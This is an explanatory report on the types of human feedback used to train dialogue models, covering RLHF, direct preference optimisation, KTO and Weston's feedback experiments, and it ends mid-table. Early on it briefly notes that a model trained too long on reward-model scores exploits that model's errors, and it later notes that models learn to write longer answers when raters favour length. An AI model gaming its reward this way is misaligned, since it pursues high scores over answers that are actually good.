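# Types of human feedback used to train dialogue models, and their effects on model behaviour

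## What kinds of feedback can a rater give a dialogue model?

A dialogue model is a program that holds a conversation by producing text, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Its behaviour, from its tone to how readily it admits a mistake, depends largely on people's judgements of earlier answers. A rater is a person whose judgements developers use to shape this behaviour, and may be a crowdworker, a contractor, a domain expert or an ordinary user. Some raters only press a thumbs-down button, while others explain an error or write the right answer themselves. These kinds of feedback differ in what they require of the rater and in how developers can use them to change the model.

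### The usual order of training

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then continued with text about an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gave the name and his dates in office, then stopped.

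Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It still trains the model to predict the next token, but only on prompts paired with good answers, so the model learns to produce similar answers.

Raters' judgements usually enter at the third step. Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. They use the reward model in place of raters because reinforcement learning needs more judgements than people can give in time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a learner would learn slowly if it had to wait for a person to score each action.

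In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and too much training on its scores leads the model to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. A larger β keeps the model closer to that starting point. Training the reward model and then carrying out this last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

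OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for later models, and ChatGPT largely followed its methods. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT took on the order of 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Later recipes are larger. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million fine-tuning examples, most of them written by other language models, and about a million pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. In its final stage, a program rather than a rater checked answers, for example to maths problems. DeepSeek relied mainly on such automatic checks to train R1. Many developers also skip the reward model and train the dialogue model directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Machine-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning. For comparisons, academic researchers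 find machine judgements about as useful as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat human judgements as a competitive advantage.

### One wrong answer and the possible responses to it

Suppose a user asks why summer is warmer than winter, and the model gives a short, fluent but wrong answer, that Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. The seasons occur because Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half of the year. The mistake is common, and a rater may make it too.

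The simplest feedback a rater can give is a verdict, such as "good" or "bad". *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, defines human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a piece of feedback. A verdict rates a single answer as 0 or 1. A rater can reject an answer that says distance from the sun causes the seasons without knowing the real cause, as long as they know that distance isn't it. Developers can use verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, or they can fine-tune the model on the answers that raters marked as good. With fine-tuning, a "bad" verdict only removes the answer from the training data.

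A rating scores an answer on a scale. One rater might give the seasons answer 1 out of 5 because it is false, and another might give it 3 because it is clear and on topic. Each rater has to decide how much a fault matters and apply that standard consistently over hundreds of answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes ratings as more expressive than comparisons but often poorly calibrated, with more inconsistency between raters. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the reward model learns to predict the rater's score, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and that score.

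For a comparison, the rater sees a second answer, perhaps one that attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis, and picks the better of the two without using a rating scale. Someone who could not have explained the seasons may still recognise the right explanation next to a wrong one, but may also pick whichever sounds more familiar. The rater picks a winner even if both answers are wrong. Developers then train the reward model to give the winner the higher score, using a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. Developers often ask raters to rank several answers and then split the ranking into pairs, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes.

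Developers can also give the rater a list of written rules and ask which ones the answer breaks. A rule label for the seasons answer might be "states a falsehood as fact". The rater needs to know the rules as well as the subject, and must judge each rule separately from their overall impression of the answer. DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow (2022) had rules about correctness, harm and helpfulness, and its developers fine-tuned it on preferred dialogues that complied with them. Developers can also use rule labels to train a separate reward model for each rule.

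A hint gives away part of the solution. For example, "Remember that Australia has its summer in December" rules out distance from the Sun as the cause of the seasons, since both hemispheres are equally far from the Sun at any moment, but it does not mention the Earth's tilt. To give a hint, the rater must know the answer or at least see what the model has overlooked. Developers can have the model try again using the hint, then train on the second attempt if it is better. The hint itself is not useful as text for the model to reproduce.

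A critique explains what is wrong with a response: "The answer blames distance, but Earth is closest to the Sun in January, so distance cannot be the reason." The rater has to find the error and put it into words. *RLHF Deciphered* cites a finding that this takes about three times as long as a comparison. The extra time may be worthwhile because a critique can apply beyond the one prompt. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. Telling the pupil "you forgot to carry" also helps with later sums, whereas giving the answer, 35, corrects only this one.

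Critiques fit less easily into RLHF, because a reward model returns a number and a critique is a text. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders the available methods by how much of the critique's text they keep. At one end, developers train the model on a prompt, a critique of a first answer, and the revised answer. At the other end, they keep only the judgement, as a preference between two answers.

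To give a correction, the rater supplies the right answer or edits the wrong one. This demands the most of the rater, who must know about the tilt and be able to explain it at the right length and in the right tone. A correction can be used directly in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce it. It can also train a reward model, because the corrected answer and the original form a comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses corrections this way.

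Self-assessment is a judgement about one's own output, and both raters and models can give it. A rater can add "I am about 60 per cent sure" to a verdict, and developers can then give the verdict less weight or send the answer to someone who knows more. This requires raters to have some awareness of the limits of their knowledge. A rater who firmly believes something false will report high confidence in a wrong verdict. A model can also estimate how likely its answer is to be right, or criticise the answer and revise it, and developers can then train on the revision. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction degrades when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. Revision also cannot supply a relevant fact that the model lacks.

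### Evaluation, instruction and signals nobody asked for

In most of these kinds of feedback, the rater either judges what the model did or shows it what to do. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, after surveying 141 papers on feedback to learning agents, including robots and language models. They sort feedback along nine dimensions, of which the rater's intent is the most useful here. A rater may evaluate, instruct, describe (supply background such as a rule or a constraint), or not intend to give feedback at all.

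Verdicts, ratings, comparisons and rule labels are evaluations, although the rules themselves are descriptions. A correction is an instruction. Hints and critiques fall between evaluation and instruction. The critique about January is a negative judgement of the answer, but it also includes a fact that helps to correct it, and a hint is an incomplete instruction. Metz and colleagues, like many researchers in reinforcement learning, use "critique" for a bare judgement of good or bad, which this report calls a verdict.

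When raters only evaluate answers, the model has to produce the good answer itself. If every answer it tries gives distance as the cause, raters can mark them all as bad without ever showing the model the right explanation. With an instruction, a rater can supply that explanation directly, but only if they know it.

The framework also classifies feedback by who initiates it. A paid rater responds to a request, so developers choose which answers the rater judges. A user who presses thumbs-down unasked has chosen which answer to judge, and probably felt strongly about it. Metz and colleagues argue that developers should weight such volunteered feedback differently, and that silence from someone who could have objected may count as agreement. However, a silent user may simply have closed the window.

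Developers infer implicit feedback from what the user does next, without asking the user to judge anything. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a classification by Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) that covers praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction. After the seasons answer, a dissatisfied user might rephrase the question, say the answer is wrong, say it is wrong and mention the Earth's tilt, or ask for something that was missing. These replies range from near-verdicts to near-corrections. Before training on this feedback, developers need a method, typically another model, to identify which replies contain it.

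Sources differ on what counts as implicit feedback. Metz and colleagues classify natural-language feedback as implicit because a program has to interpret it to produce a number, whereas *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as explicit.

### How much information each kind can carry

If a kind of feedback lets a rater choose among N different messages, each message carries at most log₂ N bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

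| Feedback | Possible messages | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison of two answers | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of four answers, no ties | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Labels for five separate rules | 32 | 5 bits |
| Correction of 40 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000⁴⁰ | about 660 bits |

A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons but fewer than six bits of information, because if A beats B and B beats C, we already know that A beats C. The figure for the correction is a very loose upper bound, since most strings of 40 tokens are nonsense and real sentences are predictable. Even a tenth of that figure would equal the information in 66 ideal verdicts.

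Real feedback falls short of these limits. When raters approve nine answers in ten, the average verdict carries only 0.47 bits, because it is easy to predict. Rater mistakes lose more information. If good and bad answers are equally common and the rater errs at random one time in four, a verdict carries 0.19 bits about the truth, so it takes more than five such verdicts to match one from a rater who never errs.

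The training method can discard still more information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) objects to turning critiques into single numbers for this reason. Metz and colleagues mention a simple way to do this, using a sentiment classifier that converts a remark into −1, 0 or +1. The classifier would convert the critique about January into −1, and the model would receive at most 1.6 bits of information from any remark.

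### Why more information need not mean more learning

Reinforcement learning on rewards of roughly one bit has produced some of the largest recent gains in language models, although these figures suggest corrections should work far better than any other feedback. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of fine-tuning a small add-on to a model, notes that supervised learning gives a signal for every token of an answer. The usual kind of reinforcement learning gives about one bit for the whole answer, perhaps a thousand times less per token. A training run on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the total was about 5.3 million bits, fewer than the number of parameters in even a small add-on. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic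 Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, calls the method's success puzzling because it gets so little information from each attempt, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before receiving a single reward.

One explanation is that much of the information in a written answer is irrelevant to what makes it right. A correction of the seasons answer contains the tilt of the axis, but also the rater's spelling, sentence length and choice of examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of it, with nothing to mark which part made the answer right. If the model instead produces many answers and each receives a reward, answers that mention the tilt consistently score well. Spelling varies among good and bad answers alike, so its effects cancel out. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They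 also tested the prediction that, if rewards carry less irrelevant detail, a model should be able to learn from them with very little room to store what it learns.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, while allowing only 13 numbers to change. Its score on a set of school-level maths problems rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance as reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a sparse signal can train a model efficiently, but the conditions were favourable. A program compared each answer with the known solution, so the rewards had none of the errors that raters make. The researchers also note that Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems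 during pretraining, so a few bits could have been enough to bring out an existing skill. A thumbs-down could not teach a model about the tilt of the Earth's axis if its training data had never covered it.

Human rewards reflect more than accuracy. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, length will correlate with reward just as accuracy does, and the model will learn to write longer answers as well as more accurate ones.

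Types of feedback also differ in how much effort they take and how reliable they are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the trade-off between rich feedback and efficient collection as a fundamental limit of RLHF, and notes that corrections take high effort and depend on the rater's skill. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons and rankings to be the most consistent over time, because the rater only chooses among given answers, and expect free demonstrations to vary most. A rater who believes the distance story does limited damage with a wrong verdict, but a wrong correction gives the model a complete false explanation to reproduce word for word. Metz and colleagues therefore recommend experts for specialised subjects, with tools that let them instruct and describe, and put more weight on simple, low-effort feedback for matters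 that most people can judge.

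## What do hints and corrections add to a plain yes or no?

To measure what hints and corrections add, researchers have to keep the questions, the answers and the model the same and change only the teacher's reply. Weston (2016) did this in *Dialog-based Language Learning*. The teacher was a program that filled in templates, and the models were small networks that could only pick an answer from a list. A present-day model would score very differently, but the experiment is still useful because it separates the content of a reply from a training method's ability to use that content.

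### Ten forms of supervision

Weston adapted two existing sets of questions. In the first, each question follows a very short story about people moving between rooms, and the model trains on 1,000 questions. The second has about 96,000 training questions on films, and the model can look up about 85,000 facts in a database.

In one story, Mary goes to the hallway, John goes to the bathroom, and Mary then goes to the kitchen. The teacher asks "Where is Mary?" and a learner wrongly answers "bedroom". Four of the ten forms differ in how the teacher replies.

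| Form | Reply to "bedroom" |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "No, that's incorrect." |
| Hint | "No, they are downstairs." |
| Supporting fact | "No, because Mary travelled to the kitchen." |
| Correction | "No, the answer is kitchen." |

The hint gives the category of the right answer, such as "No, it is a director" for a question about who made a film. The supporting fact is a short critique, and in the stories it comes close to a correction because it names the room.

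When the learner answers correctly, the teacher confirms it in words and also gives a reward, a separate signal outside the text. Weston compares this reward to a nod of the head. Without the reward, "yes" and "no" are just two strings to the network, and nothing marks "yes" as better.

The remaining six forms change who answers, how often rewards come, or when the information arrives. In one, the learner is an expert who always answers correctly, and the teacher makes no comment. Another mixes the expert's answers with ordinary right-or-wrong feedback. Two forms keep the corrections, but one rewards only half of the right answers and the other rewards none. Weston calls the version without rewards "no feedback", although the teacher still replies in words. In the last two, a learner who has made a mistake asks "Can you help me?", and the teacher gives the answer or a relevant fact.

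Weston also fixed the learner's answers in advance, at 50%, 10% or 1% accuracy. The model being trained learned from transcripts of these exchanges, without interacting with the teacher, and then had to answer new questions on its own.

### Three ways to learn from a transcript

Every method used a memory network, which converts the question into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with a vector for each sentence of the story, or for each relevant fact in the film database. Sentences or facts that match better get more weight. The network adds the weighted sum of their vectors to the question's vector and repeats the comparison, so that it can use one fact to find another. It then scores every candidate answer against the result and turns the scores into probabilities.

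*Imitation* trains the network to assign high probability to the learner's answers. This worked well when the learner was an expert, and the network answered 100% of the story questions and 80% of the film questions correctly. When the learner was right one time in ten, most of the answers the network imitated were wrong, and it scored 29% on film questions with verdicts.

*Reward-based imitation* copies only the answers that earned a reward, much like fine-tuning on answers with a "good" verdict. The network no longer copies mistakes, but it has few examples to learn from when the learner is usually wrong. If the learner is right 1% of the time, only about 960 of the 96,000 film answers remain. The method also discards the teacher's response to each wrong answer, so a correction that names the kitchen has no more effect than a bare "no".

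*Forward prediction* trains the network to predict the teacher's reply. The network reads the question and the story as before and arrives at a probability for each candidate answer, without seeing what the learner said. It then averages the vectors of all the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, and marks the learner's answer by adding an extra vector, β, to that candidate. If pᵢ is the probability of candidate i, yᵢ its vector and a the learner's answer, the result is

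o = Σ pᵢyᵢ + pₐβ

The amount of β in the result is therefore the probability that the network gave to the learner's answer. The network adds o to its representation of the question and story, then scores a list of possible replies. Training raises the probability of the reply that the teacher gave. After training, Weston removed the layers that predict replies, and the remaining network answered questions in the usual way.

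### Why predicting the reply teaches the answer

If the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.02, the result contains 0.9β when the learner said "kitchen" and 0.02β when it said "bedroom". The later layers can learn that a large amount of β goes with replies such as "Yes, that's right!" and a small amount with replies such as "Wrong". If the network spreads its probability evenly over the rooms, the amount of β is the same in both cases and doesn't help distinguish a "yes" from a "no". Training to predict replies therefore pushes probability towards the true answers, without needing any signal that "yes" is the better reply.

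Forward prediction reached 93% on the story questions when it had only the wording of verdicts to predict and the learner was right half of the time. Corrections give the network more to learn from. It cannot predict "No, the answer is kitchen" rather than the same sentence with another room unless it has worked out where Mary is, so it learns as much from a wrong answer as from a right one. With corrections and no rewards, forward prediction scored between 98% and 100% at all three levels of learner skill. Reward-based imitation had no rewarded answer to copy and scored between 20% and 29%, about what guessing would give.

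The network can predict verdicts without learning the answers. Weston's learner normally picked its wrong answers at random, and he suspected that this made the task easier, so he tried a learner that said "bathroom" in half of its mistakes. Accuracy fell from 93% to 68%, presumably because "bathroom" had become a clue that a "no" would follow. Real mistakes also have patterns. If a model repeatedly attributes the seasons to the distance to the Sun, it will keep getting the same "no", and a network could learn to predict that from the word "distance" alone.

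### Results on the film questions

The film questions are harder than the stories and leave more room for differences between replies. The table gives the percentage of new film questions that learners answered correctly with each method. In each cell, the first number is for a learner that was right 10% of the time and the second is for one that was right 1%.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Both together |
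|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 32 / 26 | 34 / 24 | 53 / 34 |
| Hint | 32 / 28 | 58 / 42 | 54 / 32 |
| Supporting fact | 32 / 26 | 44 / 33 | 53 / 40 |
| Correction | 32 / 27 | 57 / 58 | 65 / 62 |

Reward-based imitation scored almost the same in every row because it never uses the teacher's words. Forward prediction gained little from a plain yes or no, but a lot from hints and corrections. With the 10% learner, a hint helped as much as the full answer. With the 1% learner, hints were much less useful, while corrections remained just as useful.

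The likely reason is that the network learns nothing from a reply it can predict without finding the answer. When 99 answers in 100 are wrong, a network that always predicts "no" is almost always right, and the average verdict carries only 0.08 bits of information. Hints on film questions are also predictable, because the words "Who directed" are enough for the network to predict "No, it is a director". It can only predict a correction by finding the director's name.

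Supporting facts did worse than hints on films but better on the stories with the 1% learner, where forward prediction scored 100% with supporting facts and 66% with hints. Film facts may have been harder to use because they can list a title and several actors, whereas a supporting fact in a story is one short sentence containing the right room.

The value of hints and corrections also depends on how often the learner is already right. Corrections made the largest difference when right answers were rare. When the learner was right half of the time, it had about 48,000 right answers to copy, and explaining the wrong ones added almost nothing. The combined method then scored between 66% and 70% with all four kinds of reply.

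Weston combined the methods by having them share one network and alternating training steps between them. Averaged over all ten forms, the combination scored 69%, 60% and 50% at the three levels of skill, against 52%, 45% and 40% for forward prediction alone. Rewards identify the answers worth repeating, and the replies provide information about the others. With hints and the 1% learner, however, the combination did worse than forward prediction alone. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used reply prediction in addition to rewards in large language models, in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*.

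Forward prediction did badly when the useful reply came late. On the stories, forward prediction scored 96% to 99% when the learner received a correction at once, but 15% to 23% when the learner had to ask for the correction and received it a turn later. Weston attributes this to the distance between the question and the feedback. The delay did less harm on films.

### What the reviewers questioned

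In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016), one reviewer of Weston's work pointed out that reward-based imitation is a weak baseline for forward prediction because it ignores corrections that state the answer. The reviewer asked for a stronger baseline that learns from them. A few lines of code could have taken the name from "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" and trained the network to imitate it. Such a baseline would have had the same information as the network that imitated an expert, which scored 80% on films. Forward prediction with corrections never scored above 60%, and combining it with reward-based imitation never scored above 69%. The same reviewer wondered whether the gap arose because the network has to extract the answer from a sentence.

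Forward prediction can therefore use replies whose form isn't known in advance, but it is wasteful when the reply is a correction in a fixed template, because the answer can be extracted directly. It is better suited to hints, which don't contain the answer.

Another reviewer noted the lack of error estimates. On the stories, scores that should all have matched guessing ranged from 20% to 29%, so differences of a few points there mean little. The gap on films between 24% with verdicts and 58% with corrections is far too large to dismiss as noise. Reviewers also objected that people mix kinds of feedback without saying which they are giving, while Weston's teacher used one kind at a time. One doubted that users in real conversations would say "right" or "wrong" so plainly.

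### When the model learns from its own answers

Later that year, a team that included Weston took up two of these problems. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) objected that the learner in the earlier transcripts depended on someone who already knew the answers and answered correctly at a chosen rate. A real system cannot answer correctly at first and has to learn from feedback on its own attempts. The team let the model answer, collected the teacher's replies, retrained the model and repeated the process.

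On the story questions, the scripted teacher corrected wrong answers, confirmed right ones and rewarded half of the right ones. In each round, the model answered a full set of questions and then trained on the teacher's replies until it stopped improving. Its accuracy on new questions, in per cent, changed as follows.

| Method | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 74 | 87 | 90 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
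| Forward prediction | 99 | 96 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 29 |
| Forward prediction, balanced | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Both together | 99 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 |

Reward-based imitation improved steadily because each round produced more right answers to copy. Forward prediction almost solved the task after one round but collapsed in the fourth. By the end of the third, the model hardly ever made a mistake, so nearly every reply in the next batch was some version of "yes". The model could predict such replies without using the story, and it learned to do so. Its answers got worse, the teacher corrected many of them, and the next batch was varied enough to learn from again. The model recovered, then collapsed once more.

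Weston's 1% learner had the same weakness, because nearly every verdict it received was a "no". Forward prediction needs replies that differ from one answer to the next, and they stop differing when the answers are nearly all right, just as they do when the answers are nearly all wrong.

Li and colleagues stopped the collapse by balancing the data. They grouped similar replies and drew training examples equally from each group, so that the few corrections counted as much as the many confirmations. Making the model answer at random half of the time also worked, because it ensured that some answers were wrong. When the model answered at random only a quarter of the time, accuracy still dropped to 26% in the fourth round. Adding reward-based imitation also stabilised training, without either measure.

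Random answers also mattered for reward-based imitation when the researchers updated the model after every small batch. Without them, the model could settle on a few answers that had earned rewards and never try the others. Li and colleagues also tested REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from both rewarded and unrewarded answers. It performed about as well as reward-based imitation with the right amount of random answering.

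### Replies written by people

To address the second problem, the scripted teacher, Li and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write questions about films in their own words. They trained a model on 1,000 of these questions with known answers, and it then answered 33.3% of about 8,000 test questions correctly. The model next answered another 10,000 questions, and crowdworkers wrote a reply to each answer in whatever form they liked.

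Many of the raters' replies combined several kinds of feedback. When the model answered a question about who wrote *Coraline* with a genre, the rater explained that this was a genre and offered two names. Another rater told the model that it had given a person's name when the question asked for a genre, but did not give the right genre. The researchers computed the rewards from the known answers rather than from the raters' replies, so the rewards contained no human error.

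Training with rewards for all 10,000 answers, but without the written replies, raised accuracy to 37.5%. Forward prediction of the written replies, without rewards, raised it to 35.8%. Combining the two raised it to 44.1%, which is 10.8 points above the starting model and more than the 6.7 points the separate gains add up to.

The model made most of that larger gain without the new rewards. When Li and colleagues withheld them all and trained it on the many written replies, along with the original 1,000 known answers, it still reached 43.1%. Adding rewards for the 10,000 new answers raised the score by one point.

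The researchers then wrote scripted replies to the same 10,000 answers. With full rewards and both methods, accuracy was 40.8% with scripted verdicts, 47.8% with an even mix of verdicts and corrections, and 49.4% with corrections alone. The raters' freely written replies gave 44.1%, between the scripted verdicts and the mix. Their replies contained more than a yes or no but were harder to learn from than a fixed template. Forward prediction of scripted verdicts without imitation reduced accuracy to 18.8%, well below where the model had started.

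Li and colleagues also trained the network directly on known answers to the crowdworkers' questions. It scored 42.9% with 5,000 known answers and 47.6% with 10,000. Training on the first 1,000 answers and 10,000 written replies therefore worked about as well as training on 5,000 known answers. Training with scripted corrections worked better than training on 10,000 known answers, though the model had seen 11,000 questions by then.

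In this test, each crowdworker saw the right answers next to the model's answer, so none of them could mislead the model through ignorance. The researchers could also have trained the model on those answers directly and done better. The result is evidence that a model can learn from feedback in varied human wording, but the test did not measure how much raters would have taught the model if they had relied on their own knowledge.

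### Help before the answer

A learner can also get a hint before it answers. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) developed the "Can you help me?" forms of the first experiment into a separate study, *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*. Their model could ask what a misspelled question meant, whether a certain fact was relevant, or what the answer was when its database lacked it. The teacher helped, and the model had to answer after some unrelated questions or a clarification.

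Models that could ask questions during both training and testing did best. In a version with crowdworkers as teachers, a model that could check which fact was relevant scored 77.4%, compared with 71.2% for one that never asked. When the needed fact was missing from the database, the scores were 79.7% and 30.8%. The second gap is large partly because the teacher's help contained the answer, though the model still had to remember it and connect it to the question when it was asked again. Each figure is the best of ten runs.

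The researchers then tested the models without help. The one trained with relevance checks fell to 67.9%, below the one that had never asked anything. On scripted questions with misspellings, a model trained to ask for a clearer wording scored 88.9% with help and 64.0% without it. A model trained without help scored 75.4% without it. Li and colleagues compare this to a student who comes to depend on the teacher's answers and struggles in the exam. The model had learned to use the extra information when it was available, which is a different skill from answering better without it.

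In another experiment, the model chose whether to ask questions. It gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and received a penalty for each question to represent the teacher's patience. As the penalty rose, models with complete information were the first to stop asking. Models with gaps in their knowledge kept asking at higher penalties, and their accuracy fell when they stopped.

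## Do verdicts, ratings and comparisons teach the same thing?

Much of the feedback that developers collect today contains no words. Lambert reports that they usually train on comparisons and often keep ratings only as extra information, while released products commonly have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A developer can turn two ratings into a comparison, or split a comparison into one good verdict and one bad one. But people do not always rank answers the same way in each format, and a comparison does not show how much better the preferred answer is.

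### How a comparison becomes a score

When a rater prefers the tilt explanation of the seasons to the distance explanation, neither answer gets a number, yet the reward model has to produce one for each. Developers bridge this gap with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a and b are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, then

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

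The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 5 gives over 99%. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ(winner's score − loser's score)

Suppose a reward model at the start of training gives the distance answer 1.5 and the tilt answer 1.0. It predicts that the tilt answer will win with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. The rater picks the tilt answer, so the loss is 0.97. Training then raises the tilt answer's score and lowers the distance answer's. The strength of this push is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.62. Once the tilt answer leads by 2 points, the prediction is 88%, the loss is 0.13 and the push is only 0.12, so a comparison the model already predicts well hardly changes it.

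The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning. An answer about the seasons that scores 3 may be worse than an answer about tax law that scores 1.

A comparison also doesn't include the reason for the choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that raters weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness together, while the model receives only the resulting choice. They trained ten language models as reward models on comparisons that Anthropic had published. All scored below 0.74 on a measure of ranking accuracy where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best score rose to 0.84 when they also supplied each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal.

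### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived direct preference optimisation from the usual goal of RLHF, a high score with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model, or reference model. The model that best meets this goal has a known form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

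π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the score. The best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the score. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because that would mean scoring every possible answer. Solving the formula for the score, however, gives

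r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference depends only on how much more or less likely each answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. Developers put this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the difference between reward model scores, and train the dialogue model directly with that loss.

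Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the tilt answer and halved that of the distance answer. The logarithms of these changes are 0.69 and −0.69, so after multiplying by β the tilt answer leads by 0.14, and its predicted chance of winning is only 53%. To reach 88%, training must shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. Modest changes per token can produce this shift, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both answers are 40 tokens long, a factor of 1.65 per token is enough.

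The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Rafailov and colleagues found that their method matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning, but they left open how well it would generalise to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

### Learning from separate verdicts

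Neither method can use a lone thumbs-down, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) for such verdicts. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses differently from gains.

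KTO starts with the same logarithm as direct preference optimisation, r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It then subtracts a reference point, z₀, which estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the value of an answer as

- λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) after a good verdict
- λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) after a bad verdict

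Training increases this value, so the model becomes more likely to give answers that raters approved and less likely to give those they rejected. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers correct for an imbalance between approvals and rejections. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, they could give each thumbs-up ten times the weight of a thumbs-down.

The curve of σ is steepest in the middle and flattens at both ends. Under KTO, a verdict therefore has little effect when the model's probabilities strongly agree or strongly disagree with it. Direct preference optimisation still makes large updates when the disagreement is strong. KTO's smaller updates limit the damage from a rater who presses the wrong button, but the model may also learn little from a correct verdict against an answer it strongly favours.

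Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO competitive with direct preference optimisation in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. They also discarded 90% of the good answers from one dataset, which left most bad answers without a matching good one. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did at least as well with KTO as with direct preference optimisation on the full data. However, the verdicts came from comparisons, with the winner counted as good and the loser as bad. A rater who judged the answers separately might have called both good or both bad. The experiment shows that KTO can work without paired answers, but it doesn't test the method on verdicts that people gave to single answers.

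### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Converting one format into another assumes that people would rank two answers the same way in both. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Crowdworkers scored 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Other crowdworkers saw the same answers in 500 pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three raters' judgements of each item, converted the ratings into comparisons and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons. They ran the same test on about 42,000 pairs with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as the rater.

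| Result for a pair of answers | People | GPT-3.5 |
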